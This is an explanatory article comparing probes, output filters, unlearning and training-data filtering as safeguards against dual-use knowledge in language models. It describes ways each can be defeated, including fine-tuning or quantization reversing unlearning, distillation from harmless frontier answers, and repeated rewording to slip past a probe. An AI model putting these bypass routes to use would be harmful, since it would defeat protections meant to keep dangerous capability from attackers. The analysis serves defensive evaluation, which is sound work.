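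Filtering the training data also does nothing about information that reaches the model later. A user can paste a restricted document into the prompt, or the model may find one on the web, and a capable model can then explain it. Li and colleagues add that users can restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. A hosted model with filtered training data may therefore still need a probe to monitor how it uses text from prompts and the web.

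Two newer approaches try to keep the knowledge separate instead of discarding it. In December 2025, Anthropic described a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to some of a model's parameters, which the developer can then delete. The method tolerates labeling errors better than filtering does, and restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after conventional unlearning.

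GRAM, a method published in July 2026, puts knowledge of different dual-use subjects into modules that the developer can switch on or off. If it works at full scale, one model could serve both the public and vetted experts, and the public version would not contain the dual-use knowledge. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on a frontier-sized model or used it in any Claude model. The tests measured how well models predict text rather than how well they perform real tasks. Some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

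*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes training a model on documents containing false facts about the restricted subject. If the model can't distinguish the true facts from the false ones, the true ones are of little use. However, legitimate users would get false answers too, unless the false facts are confined to details that only an attacker needs.

### Models that anyone can download

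The choice of method matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can publish a probe or an output filter with the weights, and a business may use it to protect its customers, but an attacker will leave it out. GUARD-IT does not protect against such an attacker either, because it is also software that runs alongside the model.

Conventional unlearning does remain in place when someone downloads the weights, but that person has what they need to reverse it. Retraining the model on a few related facts can restore the rest of the removed knowledge. Resetting neurons or removing a direction from the model's activations is faster, but an attacker would first have to find the right neurons or direction, which is easier with a copy of the original model for comparison.

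Unlearning can even be reversed by accident. People often quantize a downloaded model, reducing the precision of its weights so that it fits on a smaller computer. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Turani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that quantization partly reverses unlearning, which is one reason they avoid changing weights.

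Data filtering is therefore the strongest of the four main options for open weights. Its protection isn't permanent, since anyone with the restricted texts and enough computing power can train the model on them. An attacker may not need those texts. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from guarded frontier models recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. Because those answers are harmless, a probe on the frontier model shouldn't flag them.

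The table compares the four methods, with unlearning meaning changes to the weights.

| Method | Where it works | Harm to legitimate users | Ease of updating | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hosted models | False alarms, which the developer can reduce for vetted users | Easy: refit a small classifier or move the threshold | All the knowledge |
| Output filter | Hosted models | False alarms, plus some delay | Fairly easy: revise the instructions or retrain a separate model | All the knowledge |
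| Unlearning | Hosted and open models, but often easy to reverse with the weights | Everyone loses the knowledge, and related subjects may suffer | Harder: each change needs more training and new tests for damage | Often most of the knowledge |
| Data filtering | Hosted and open models | Everyone loses the knowledge and some harmless material | Hardest: a real change needs a new training run | Little in the weights, but the model can use restricted text from outside |

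The column on updating matters less for open models, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, however quickly it can produce a better version.

### The missing head-to-head test

None of these studies tests a probe and an unlearned version of the same model against the same attackers. Unlearning studies usually report accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, while probe studies report the share of restricted requests caught at a fixed false positive rate. Neither measure can be converted into the other. A reader can't tell from an accuracy of 26% how many useful answers an attacker would get, or from a true positive rate of 90% whether the model knew the answers to the 10% of requests the probe missed.

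Pan and Wang came close to such a comparison. Their second baseline is very similar to a probe: a linear classifier on vectors computed by a language model. They tested it only on the invented authors in TOFU, because training it requires labelled innocent examples and WMDP has none. The matched innocent questions that researchers now generate for probes could serve as those examples.

A fair test would need to let attackers try more than once. Suppose the original model can usefully answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions and an unlearned model can answer 12. A probe that blocks 90% of the original model's answers looks better on a single try, because it lets only 8 through. But if the attacker rewords each question and tries five times, with an independent 10% chance of getting past the probe each time, about 41% of the questions eventually succeed, which gives 33 useful answers. The unlearned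 model's number stays near 12 if it has lost the knowledge. If it still has the knowledge and only suppresses it when it recognizes the topic, rewording could raise the number as it does with the probe.

The test would also need to compare the two systems at the same level of harm to legitimate users. An unlearned model that answers virology questions badly may harm a biologist as much as a probe that blocks those questions, but only the probe's mistakes show up as refusals. Testers could give both systems the same harmless expert questions and count the useful answers. They could then compare how many dangerous answers each system gives when both are equally helpful to the experts.

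A model with both safeguards would be worth including in the comparison. If their failures were independent, an attack would rarely get past both. But disguising a request so that unlearning doesn't suppress the answer might also lower the probe's score, because both safeguards depend on how the model represents the subject. The developer would also have to fit the probe after unlearning, since methods like RMU change activations most on the texts the probe has to detect.
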